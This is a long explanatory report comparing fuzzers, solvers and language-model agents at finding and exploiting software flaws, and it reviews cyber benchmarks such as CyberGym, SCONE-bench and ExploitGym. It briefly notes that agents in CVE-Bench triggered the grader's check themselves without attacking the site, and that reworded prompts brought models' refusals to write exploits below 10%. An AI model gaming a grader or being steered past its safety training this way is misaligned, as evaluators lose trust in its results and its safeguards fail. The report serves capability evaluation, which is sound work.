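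Several teams have kept using their systems since the contest. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and patched 36 by May 2026. Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of the vulnerabilities and confirmed another eight. The team 42-b3yond-6ug reported 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten zero-days in other software. A maintainer's confirmation is stronger evidence than a contest point because the maintainer knows what the software is supposed to withstand. But these counts don't measure how efficient the systems are, because they leave out the number of rejected reports and the cost of the searches.

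## Older tools and language models on the same kind of target

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge combined fuzzers with language models, so their scores do not show how well either would have done alone. Google made a more direct comparison in 2024 by running a fuzzer on a program in which its AI agent had just found a flaw. Sean Heelan, who criticized the early exploit generators, has tried both search-based tools and language models on language interpreters, which run code written in languages such as Python and JavaScript.

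### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep is a language-model agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, an open-source database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before it reached an official release.

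As a starting point, the researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, with the trivial ones removed, and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain in the current code. Attackers often work this way too, because they can use a fix for one mistake to look for similar ones. The agent could also browse the code and run SQLite in a debugger.

In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent began by adapting a test that came with one of the changes, but the test failed because it needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent then looked for a built-in feature that would reach the same code, and the one it chose happened to contain a different mistake. The feature handled ordinary column numbers but not −1, which SQLite uses as a special code. The agent was vague about what it was looking for until the program crashed, and then it explained the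 flaw accurately.

The crash came from a safety check that programmers switch on for testing. Without it, SQLite would have written outside the memory set aside for the data, which the researchers considered likely to be exploitable. Big Sleep therefore produced a PoV rather than an exploit.

Fuzzers had missed the flaw mostly because nobody had run them on the code that contained it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, tested SQLite without the faulty feature. Another harness contained an older version of the code without the flaw. A third setup covered the program Big Sleep examined, but few people seem to have fuzzed with it.

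The team then ran the fuzzer AFL on that program, with starting files that contained the relevant keywords. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. The team also tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if a starting file was already very close to the crashing input. Code coverage gave AFL little guidance, much as it does not help a fuzzer guess the number 10 in Godefroid's toy program.

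This was a useful check on whether the flaw was easy to find, but it did not compare the two methods fairly. AFL makes small random changes to its inputs, and most changes to a database query make it invalid, so SQLite rejects it before running the faulty code. A fuzzer designed to write valid queries would have been a stronger baseline. Google Project Zero acknowledges that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

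The two methods also had different information and computing resources. The agent had a description of a recent code change, and its model seemed to have gained more knowledge of SQLite in training than the researchers had. A computer with 64 processor cores could get through the 150 hours in under two and a half hours. Google Project Zero does not report how much computing Big Sleep used or how many of its runs found nothing.

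Later accounts have dropped these caveats. For example, Jang, Lee and colleagues introduce *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) by saying that Big Sleep found a flaw that 150 hours of fuzzing had missed, without mentioning that AFL was poorly suited to the task.

Google reports that Big Sleep went on to find bugs in harder targets in 2025, Chrome's V8 engine and graphics code, and that the Chrome team built another agent system around Gemini in early 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. Google attributes the rise to better detection. The total covers all security fixes, so it does not show how many of the bugs Big Sleep found.

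### Searching for exploits in PHP and Python

Heelan thought earlier exploit generators were weak because they tried to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. In response, his doctoral research targeted heap overflows in interpreters, which usually take several steps to exploit.

In a heap overflow, data too long for its space overwrites whatever the program has stored next to it. If the photo viewer kept its captions on the heap, a long caption might overwrite an unimportant thumbnail or a value that controls what the viewer does next. The result depends on what the viewer has stored and deleted so far, so the attacker has to arrange the memory first.

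Solvers are poorly suited to this job. Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2018) explain in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* that the code managing a program's memory often runs to thousands of lines, with complicated data structures and loops that have no fixed limit. A formula describing all this would be enormous and might apply to only one version of the code.

Heelan and his colleagues used trial and error instead. Their tool SHRIKE generated small PHP programs at random, ran them, and checked whether the two pieces of data ended up side by side. They tested it on 30 layout problems, made by combining three known flaws with ten possible targets in memory, and allowed 12 hours for each. SHRIKE solved 21 of them, including all 15 in which it could place data cleanly but only 6 of the 15 in which each step also left unwanted data in memory. The successful searches took about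 ten minutes and 720,000 attempts on average.

*Gollum* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2019) extended this to complete exploits. It divides the work into stages and searches for a solution to each one, so it can measure its progress. It also replaces SHRIKE's random search with one that keeps the best attempts so far and varies them. In a separate test of 50 layout problems, the new search raised the average share solved from just over 60% to 83%.

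Gollum produced a working exploit in all ten of its test cases, five of which had no public exploit. The paper counts ten unique vulnerabilities, but there were nine, because the team attacked one flaw in an image library through both PHP and Python. For each case, Gollum first spent 6 to 18 hours looking for exploit primitives, running the interpreter more than a million times. It then took 27 to 53 minutes to build the first exploit.

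Gollum's perfect score is weak evidence of its success rate on heap overflows in general, because the team chose flaws that suited it. They rejected, for example, a PHP flaw that lets an attacker corrupt every eighth byte beyond a block of memory. Heelan and colleagues say that a human could exploit this flaw but Gollum could not.

They also assumed that the attacker had already found a way around memory randomization, that the memory started in a predictable state, and that the program lacked control-flow integrity, a defence that restricts where execution can jump. They described the system as "several steps" from fully automatic attacks on a target such as Chrome. Still, PHP has about 1.1 million lines of code, and they believed PHP and Python were the largest programs for which anyone had automatically built heap exploits.

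### Language models on QuickJS

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gave two language-model agents, one using Claude Opus 4.5 and the other GPT-5.2, the similar job of exploiting a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An agent he had built with Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, and no public exploit existed for either model to recall.

Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as starting a shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. Opus 4.5 may not have attempted all of them, because Heelan describes the hardest one only as a task for GPT-5.2.

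Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Most successes took less than an hour. The hardest scenario had seven protections, including memory randomization, control-flow integrity and a sandbox. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours to solve it. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and estimates the true cost at about $150.

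| | Gollum | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | PHP and Python | QuickJS |
| Flaws | Nine known flaws, chosen to suit the tool | One zero-day |
| Memory randomization | Assumed to be already defeated | Active in the hardest scenario |
| Starting state of memory | Predictable | Unknown in some scenarios |
| Successes | All ten cases | GPT-5.2 in six scenarios, Opus 4.5 in four |
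| Typical time | 6 to 18 hours of search, then under an hour | Under an hour |

The agents overcame defences that Gollum's designers had assumed it would not have to defeat. They did so without software written for one kind of flaw, whereas Gollum took about 13,000 lines of code. But neither system attempted the other's tasks. The agents' 40 exploits all used one flaw, and AEG's thousands for iwconfig also relied on a single flaw, while Gollum's tests covered more flaws and much more varied code.

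QuickJS is also far simpler than the targets that matter most to attackers. Heelan says it has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and he was careful not to claim that the agents could exploit those. In ExploitBench's main set-up, even the newer GPT-5.5 later failed to exploit V8, though Claude Mythos Preview succeeded.

The exploits got past defences only through known gaps, as human attackers usually do, but combined those gaps into new attacks. Heelan could not find a published example of GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario, but he suspected that professionals already knew the method. heise online's *AI and Security* praises him for publishing his prompts and tools, which let others check the work.

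The 2026 blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* argues that agents make "tedious mitigations useless" because they can keep improving an exploit by themselves. Heelan's experiment supports this for a small interpreter, but ExploitGym's results do not support it more generally, since standard mitigations stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits.

### What each method is good at

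Anyone can check a solver's answer, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the formula describes the problem. Heelan thinks solvers have done best at finding mistakes in integer arithmetic, because their built-in operations closely match the processor's. The heap's layout is much harder to express with those operations.

A fuzzer needs no such formula, and each attempt takes almost no computation. SHRIKE could make 720,000 attempts at a layout because it ran each one in a fraction of a second and then measured how far apart the two pieces of data were. AFL had no comparable measure of progress on the SQLite flaw. It also did not use the query's meaning, so it could not work out that a special value for a column might cause trouble.

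An agent can use what the code and its documentation mean, and it can change its approach when something fails. To do this, it is essential that the agent can run the program. *The AIpocalypse* notes that in 2025 people often asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file without testing the answer, and most of the resulting reports were unusable. Big Sleep avoided that problem because it had to produce a crash.

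But an agent's results vary a lot between runs. Jang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 five times on the same 25 Linux tasks, giving it sample code for each flaw. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run, and 21 of them at least once. The team could have reported a score of 32% from the worst run, 52% from the best, or 84% by counting every task solved at least once.

Prior knowledge also complicates the comparison. Half of Gollum's test cases already had public exploits in 2019, so a language model might now solve those cases by reproducing exploits from its training data. A solver or a conventional fuzzer can't do this, although its designers may have tuned it to familiar examples.

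Heelan expects spending on tokens to matter increasingly, since his agents kept solving harder tasks as he gave them larger budgets. Larger budgets help only if an agent can try many approaches and check the results without human help. Exploit writing suits this well because the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software. Heelan is less sure about moving through a company's network, where one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the attack. He suggests watching whether companies manage to automate the maintenance of their live systems, since an agent doing that job must also avoid irreversible mistakes.

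### Tests that favour one method

Suppose a collection of programs contains 100 flaws. A fuzzer finds 60 and an agent finds 40, with 20 found by both. If a tester uses only the 40 flaws that the fuzzer missed, the agent finds half and the fuzzer finds none. If the tester uses only the 60 that the agent missed, the fuzzer finds two thirds and the agent finds none. Both results would be accurate for the flaws tested but misleading about how the tools compare on all 100.

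Google's comparison seems to favour the agent because it began with a flaw that Big Sleep had found and existing fuzzing had not. It therefore could not reveal flaws that AFL would find and Big Sleep would miss. A fairer test would choose the programs before running either method, give both the same budget, and count every flaw that each one found. Planted flaws can also bias a comparison, since a collection full of exact-value checks, like LAVA-M, would favour a solver.

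Tests like these can still show where one tool would help another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, hybrid systems found flaws that standard fuzzing had missed. Google says it has used language models since 2023 to improve the coverage and performance of its fuzzing, but that doesn't show how much the models add to the number of flaws found.

When Heelan summarised his thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, in 2020, he predicted that future systems would use fuzzing-like search for most steps and solvers for a few precise ones, with humans filling the gaps. He and his colleagues had already tried a version of this with SHRIKE. A person wrote most of an exploit for another PHP flaw and marked where the memory needed arranging, and SHRIKE filled in the missing part in less than ten seconds. In the QuickJS experiment, the agents wrote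 the whole exploit themselves.

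## Capture-the-flag, crash and stolen-funds benchmarks for language-model agents

Google's SQLite test involved a single flaw, so it could not show which of several agents was best. For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Four well-known ones differ in what they give the agent and what they count as success:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
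|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 tasks from hacking contests | A short description, some files and sometimes a server to attack | Finding a secret string |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications, each with a critical flaw | The address of the running application, with or without a description of the flaw | Any of eight kinds of damage |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs | The source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the patched one |
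| SCONE-bench | Smart contracts that real attackers had exploited | The contract's code | Taking money in a simulation, scored by the amount |

### Four kinds of task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from four capture-the-flag contests held from 2022 to 2024. The tasks include breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and analysing programs without their source code. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time in the contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They also broke each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 47% of the credit for these questions on average, but solved only 10% of the tasks without them.

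*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws in real web applications, including WordPress add-ons and online shops. The flaws all come from about six weeks of entries in the US government's vulnerability database. An agent succeeds if it takes the site offline, reads or changes the database, logs in as administrator, or reaches one of four other goals. It receives the published description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting, even though the flaw is already public in both.

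*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires only a crash, which is less than an exploit. It uses flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found. For the photo viewer, an agent would receive the source code and a sentence saying that the viewer fails to check the length of captions in an old image format. It would then have to make a file that crashes the viewer. To rule out crashes from other flaws, the benchmark gives no credit if the file also crashes the repaired version.

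This main task is called Level 1. Level 0 leaves out the description, while Levels 2 and 3 add details of the crash and then the patch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws at Level 1 and 3.5% at Level 0.

SCONE-bench tests agents' ability to attack smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain according to fixed rules. Anthropic developed it with outside researchers. The agent has to find a flaw in a contract and use it to take the contract's funds on a local copy of the blockchain (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The score is the dollar value of those funds on the day of the real attack on the contract.

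### From under 20% to saturation

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first Cybench tests, in August 2024, solving 17.5% of the tasks. Without the smaller questions as a guide, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of technical constraints. It considers Cybench saturated.

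Sources disagree on the first CVE-Bench scores, from March 2025. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues give the best one-day result as 13% in some places and 25% in another. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 12.5% for the one-day setting and 10% for the zero-day setting. Kang's talk about the project, *CVE-Bench*, also gives 10% for zero-day attacks, compared with 60% in less realistic tests, so the lower figures are probably right. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 applications without being given descriptions of the flaws, which leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish better models.

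On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 led the first full comparison in 2025 with 17.9%. GPT-5 later scored 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks, but only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. In April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 66.6%. The security company depthfirst says in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim more than 90%, and it calls Level 1 saturated.

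In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported SCONE-bench results on 12 contracts. Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It was the only model to exploit all 12, so a better model could not score higher on the number of contracts exploited.

By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the older Cybench and CyberGym tests. The five cyber evaluations listed in its safety report on Claude Opus 5 included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but neither of the older two.

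### When the grader is wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete the task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success only if the agent has completed the task. In one customer-service test that didn't meet these conditions, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, because some requests were impossible and the test counted an empty answer as a correct refusal. This result resembles the idle system's third place in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

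CVE-Bench did not meet the second condition. In three tasks, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it. Some agents contacted it themselves, without attacking the website. In nine other tasks, the grader accepted a certain command in the database's log as proof of success, even if the command had never run. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that success rates fell by up to 10% when they fixed the first fault and by up to 32.5% when they fixed the second.

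Zhu, Jin and colleagues describe the overall correction as 33% "in absolute terms". That can't mean 33 percentage points on the full benchmark if the fixes affected only these 12 tasks, which make up 30% of it. GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% score came from the original version, so the faults may have inflated it. Grading faults can also lower scores. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, found cases in which the grader crashed and the benchmark recorded a failed attack.

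CyberGym's check is stricter about which flaw the agent triggers, but it can give no credit to inputs that are more useful to defenders than a success would be. In the first tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched version of a program, and none earned credit. Of these, 35 still crashed the newest version, and the team traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Other inputs revealed that 18 old patches were incomplete.

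Epoch AI thinks CyberGym's instructions do not make it clear enough that only the described flaw counts. It notes that leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. Many of their failures may therefore come from triggering the wrong flaw.

Other failures come from vague descriptions. Wang, Shi and colleagues used a language model to remove descriptions that lacked detail. In a sample of 300 tasks that people checked, 96% of the descriptions it had kept were detailed enough. Epoch AI separately estimated that about 5% of the tasks described the flaw too vaguely for it to be identified.

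### Remembered answers and small samples

Contamination means that a model's training data includes a test's tasks or answers. The contest organisers published detailed solutions to Cybench's tasks. In 2024, nearly half the tasks were newer than the training data of every tested model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026, all the tasks were at least two years old, so memorisation may partly explain the perfect scores.

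Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite possible evidence of contamination from another set of contest tasks. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final but earned no points on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 final may also have been harder, which could explain the result without contamination.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did equally well on both. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 5.6% represents only eight successes, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The test also can't be repeated on models whose training data extends past April 2025, the date of the newest flaw in CyberGym.

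Benchmark developers can reduce the risk. CVE-Bench now generates its secret strings when a test starts, and Steel.dev reports that its developers keep their own exploits private. The May 2026 version of SCONE-bench used only attacks reported after 1 January 2026, when the newest model's training data ended. This makes memorisation unlikely, but it limited the benchmark to 12 contracts.

The uncertainty from having few tasks is easy to estimate. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is about

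√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% margin of error is roughly twice that. For a score of 90%, the margin is about 9 percentage points with 40 tasks and 1.5 with 1,507. A perfect score on 12 contracts is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an agent that can exploit 78% of such contracts would still get all 12 about one time in 20.

SCONE-bench also gave each model eight attempts per contract and kept the best. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has about a 90% chance of exploiting a contract at least once in eight tries. Best-of-eight scoring is reasonable if an attacker can fail without consequence, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

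Scoring by money makes the effective sample even smaller. Suppose one contract holds $10 million and nine others hold $10,000 each. An agent that exploits only the first scores $10 million, and an agent that exploits the other nine scores $90,000. In the real test, Mythos Preview led largely because it exploited contracts that other models could not. No other model exploited the contract called makina, and only Opus 4.7 also exploited truebit.

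Cheng and colleagues report that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. The trend depends heavily on how much money a few contracts happened to hold, so it does not mean that the models' skill doubled at the same rate.

### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked level

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking. The two models' CyberGym scores seemed to support this. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, 1.3 percentage points behind Mythos Preview. The gap is about 20 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, and chance alone could produce it.

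Epoch AI gives two reasons for the apparent tie. One is that some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved before Anthropic finished developing it, and that checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version on 7 April, and the gap became visible when AISI tested it.

The other reason is saturation, which can hide a large difference between agents even when none scores 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which are impossible because of mistakes in their descriptions. Agent A solves 88 and Agent B solves 85. Across all 100 tasks, B failed only 25% more often than A (15 failures against 12), but on the 90 solvable tasks it failed two and a half times as often (five against two).

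The gap between the two models was clearer on harder tests such as ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview led by 157 exploits to 120. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI tried to settle the question by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. It then compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

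To keep impossible tasks from distorting the index, Epoch AI estimated the highest achievable score on some benchmarks and divided the results by it:

adjusted score = reported score ÷ highest achievable score

Epoch AI used 95% as the maximum score for CyberGym, and dividing by it raises Mythos Preview's score from 83.1% to 87.5%. For ExploitGym it used 65%, based on the developers' estimate of how many flaws allow code execution. That estimate is rough, but Epoch AI found that its conclusions hardly changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

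The index is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploitation, since several different tests show it. The size of the advance is less certain, because the intervals for the two models overlap and much of the jump comes from four benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench.

The SCONE-bench figure is also questionable. Epoch AI sensibly uses the share of contracts exploited rather than the amount of money stolen. But it describes the benchmark as 405 contracts and takes Mythos Preview's 100% from Anthropic's statement about a test on 12 contracts. If the other models' scores come from the larger set, they are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's.

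The index also provides little evidence of how well models find vulnerabilities. When Epoch AI published the index in June 2026, it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

### The 2026 successors

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a project's code without describing any flaw. The agents have to find a flaw, produce a crash and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's tests. The benchmark contains 920 known flaws from 139 projects. A final check records whether the patch also fixes the flaw the researchers had in mind.

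With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 found and patched some flaw in 65.9% of tasks but fixed the intended one in only 22.2%, so about two thirds of its successes were fixes to other flaws. A defender would welcome either result, but the 65.9% figure is a poorer measure of skill because it depends on how many easy flaws each project contains.

The $10 limit greatly lowered the success rates of more expensive models. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 37.9% of tasks with the limit and 62.6% without it. Patching was much easier than discovery, since all three newer models fixed more than 80% of the flaws when given a crashing input.

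Like CyberGym, this benchmark covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks but covers 185 of the 956 types of weakness in a standard catalogue. The leading agents scored within three percentage points of one another on their first attempts, and which one led depended on the programming language and type of weakness. A benchmark limited to a few types could therefore produce a different winner.

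Two other benchmarks take different approaches to contamination. *ZeroDayBench* copies 22 real flaws into projects that never had them, according to Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub (2026). The best of three models scored 56% in March 2026. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) is proprietary, which makes it harder to train on but harder for outsiders to check. On 5 November 2026 its top four models scored between 76% and 80%, so it may soon not distinguish them clearly.

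All four successors test whether agents can both find and repair flaws, but none shows whether an agent could turn a crash in a well-defended program into a way to run its own code.

### What high and low scores mean

| Benchmark | What a high score shows | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | The agent can solve self-contained puzzles that contain a known flaw, though it may remember some answers | The agent lacks basic hacking skills |
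| CVE-Bench | It can attack undefended web applications that have a critical flaw | It is weak at web attacks, but it may be better at other kinds |
| CyberGym, Level 1 | It can turn a description of a memory flaw into a crash | It would rarely be able to exploit such flaws, since it can't even trigger them |
| SCONE-bench | It can find and exploit flaws in contracts known to be vulnerable | It missed the most valuable contracts, so the number exploited is worth checking |

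A low score supports these conclusions only if the agent made a serious attempt. In CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini did badly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. Some models also refuse to write exploits. In early tests for *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests, even with prompts designed to get around its safety training. Small changes to the prompts brought refusals below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures would show a large improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 even if the two models were equally skilled.

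## ExploitGym: 898 known bugs and one pass mark

ExploitGym tests the ability to turn a known flaw into an attack, a step that CyberGym and its successors leave out. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the University of California, Berkeley team that built CyberGym and researchers at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy separately planned such a test in early 2026. They joined forces after one of CyberGym's developers gave a talk at the institute, and published the benchmark in May. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the authors, but the academics designed the tasks and experiments.

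### From a crashing file to a secret

Each task uses one real flaw that the software's maintainers have since fixed. For the photo viewer, an agent would receive the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an image that crashes the viewer. It would then attack a separate copy of the viewer, and could reset that copy and try again until time ran out.

That copy comes with a secret, newly generated for each test and stored where the agent has no permission to read it. The only legitimate way to get the secret is to run code with privileges that the software should not have given the agent. The agent gets no credit for an exploit primitive or any other partial success, a rule that ExploitBench set out to improve on.

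| Target | Tasks | Where the flaws came from | Defences that testers can switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace (ordinary programs and libraries) | 520 | Mostly CyberGym, plus flaws that people found without fuzzing | Memory randomization, stack canaries |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | Chrome's public bug tracker | Memory randomization, V8's sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | Google's kernelCTF programme, which collects working exploits, and its kernel fuzzing service | Memory randomization, limits on which kernel features a program can reach |

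A stack canary is a secret value stored next to a function's return address. If an overflow changes it, the program stops before it can use the corrupted address.

Wang and colleagues dropped programs that run scripts with access to files, because an agent could have read the secret without exploiting anything. They also rebuilt the userspace programs without the error detectors that fuzzers rely on, because those detectors halt a program at its first memory error and so make exploitation impossible. Some userspace flaws came without a crashing input, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the missing inputs and checked them by hand. That may have tilted this part of the benchmark slightly toward flaws that Claude models understand.

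### Checking which flaw the agent used

To pass, the attacker must capture the secret, and the judge, a second AI agent, must find that it used the assigned flaw. Old software versions usually contain other flaws, some of them easier to exploit, and a model may have memorized them during training. The judge also rejects any attempt that reproduced a public exploit.

To test the judges, two of the researchers independently examined 59 attempts that had captured the secret. Both were unsure about one. They found that 30 of the other 58 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. These results are good, but the sample is small. A judge that was wrong one time in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 58 right.

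In the audit, the Claude judge's only two mistakes were accepting 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. Such mistakes did little harm to most models' results, because both judges graded every captured secret and people settled the 19 cases out of 313 where the judges disagreed. But Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and only the Claude judge graded those. At the audit's error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to move it out of first place.

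In the audit, the researchers checked only whether each exploit used the assigned flaw, so their figures do not measure how well the judges recognise a copied exploit. This gap matters most for the kernel, because the kernelCTF flaws come with working exploits and detailed explanations that a model could have seen in training.

### Results by target

Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours at every task, with the mitigations off:

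| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Total | Secrets captured with any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

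For the best models, V8 was no harder than userspace software on this test. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in each group, while GPT-5.5 exploited 14% of the userspace flaws and 15% of those in V8. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, and the raw counts give that impression, but there are almost three times as many userspace tasks. The rates are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the share of flaws that anyone could exploit may differ between the groups. For example, flaws found by fuzzers are often less useful to an attacker, and within V8 the models did worse on these than on flaws reported by people.

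The kernel was harder for Mythos Preview, which exploited only 6% of the kernel flaws. Every process shares the kernel's memory, so an attacker can't easily predict the layout. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong. No model except Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited more than one kernel flaw. Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel as an especially strong sign of skill.

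GPT-5.5 led on the kernel by 22 exploits to 12, which suggests but does not prove that it is better at kernel exploitation. If the two models were equally good and their results independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time.

The two models also exploited partly different sets of flaws. Both succeeded on 91, Mythos Preview alone on another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone on another 29, so someone with access to both models could have exploited 186.

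### One model, four success rates

The same experiment yields several success rates for Mythos Preview. The third row below assumes that 65% of the flaws are exploitable, the midpoint of the 60 to 70% range that the developers gave Epoch AI.

| What counts | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned flaw, all 898 tasks | 157 (17.5%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| Any flaw, all 898 tasks | 226 (25.2%) | 210 (23.4%) |
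| Assigned flaw, out of an estimated 584 exploitable ones | 157 (26.9%) | 120 (20.6%) |
| Assigned flaw, mitigations on, all 898 tasks | 45 (5.0%) | 21 (2.3%) |

Mythos Preview comes first under every rule, but its lead over GPT-5.5 varies a lot. It has 31% more successes when only the assigned flaw counts, 8% more when any flaw counts, and more than twice as many with the mitigations on.

Which rate to use depends on the question. The first row is the relevant one for a maintainer deciding which bug to fix first, who wants to know whether an attacker could use that particular bug. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works. Wang and colleagues found that agents which strayed from the assigned flaw had usually come across a more powerful one nearby. More rarely, they had given up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for another. Both are real hacking skills that the first row doesn't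 count. But the 226 may also include flaws that the model remembered, so it is not a pure measure of discovery or exploitation.

The third rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how many flaws are exploitable. Mythos Preview's rate is 29% if 60% of the flaws are exploitable and 25% if 70% are. The same correction does not work for the 226 captured secrets, because an agent can capture a secret by another route even when the assigned flaw is not exploitable.

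### Mitigations on, for earlier successes only

The 5% comes from the reruns with mitigations on, which covered only the tasks that each model had already solved. This saved a lot of computing, but it makes the figure hard to interpret.

Suppose an agent can exploit a flaw in 60% of attempts with the mitigations off and 40% with them on. It gets to try with them on only if it first succeeds with them off, so it receives credit for the harder version 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time instead of 40%. The 45 successes therefore probably undercount what Mythos Preview could do against these defences.

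Yet the fall from 157 to 45 also overstates how much the mitigations helped. Agents' results vary from run to run, so Mythos Preview would have failed some of the 157 tasks on a second try even with the mitigations still off. Rerunning the tasks that way would have shown how many.

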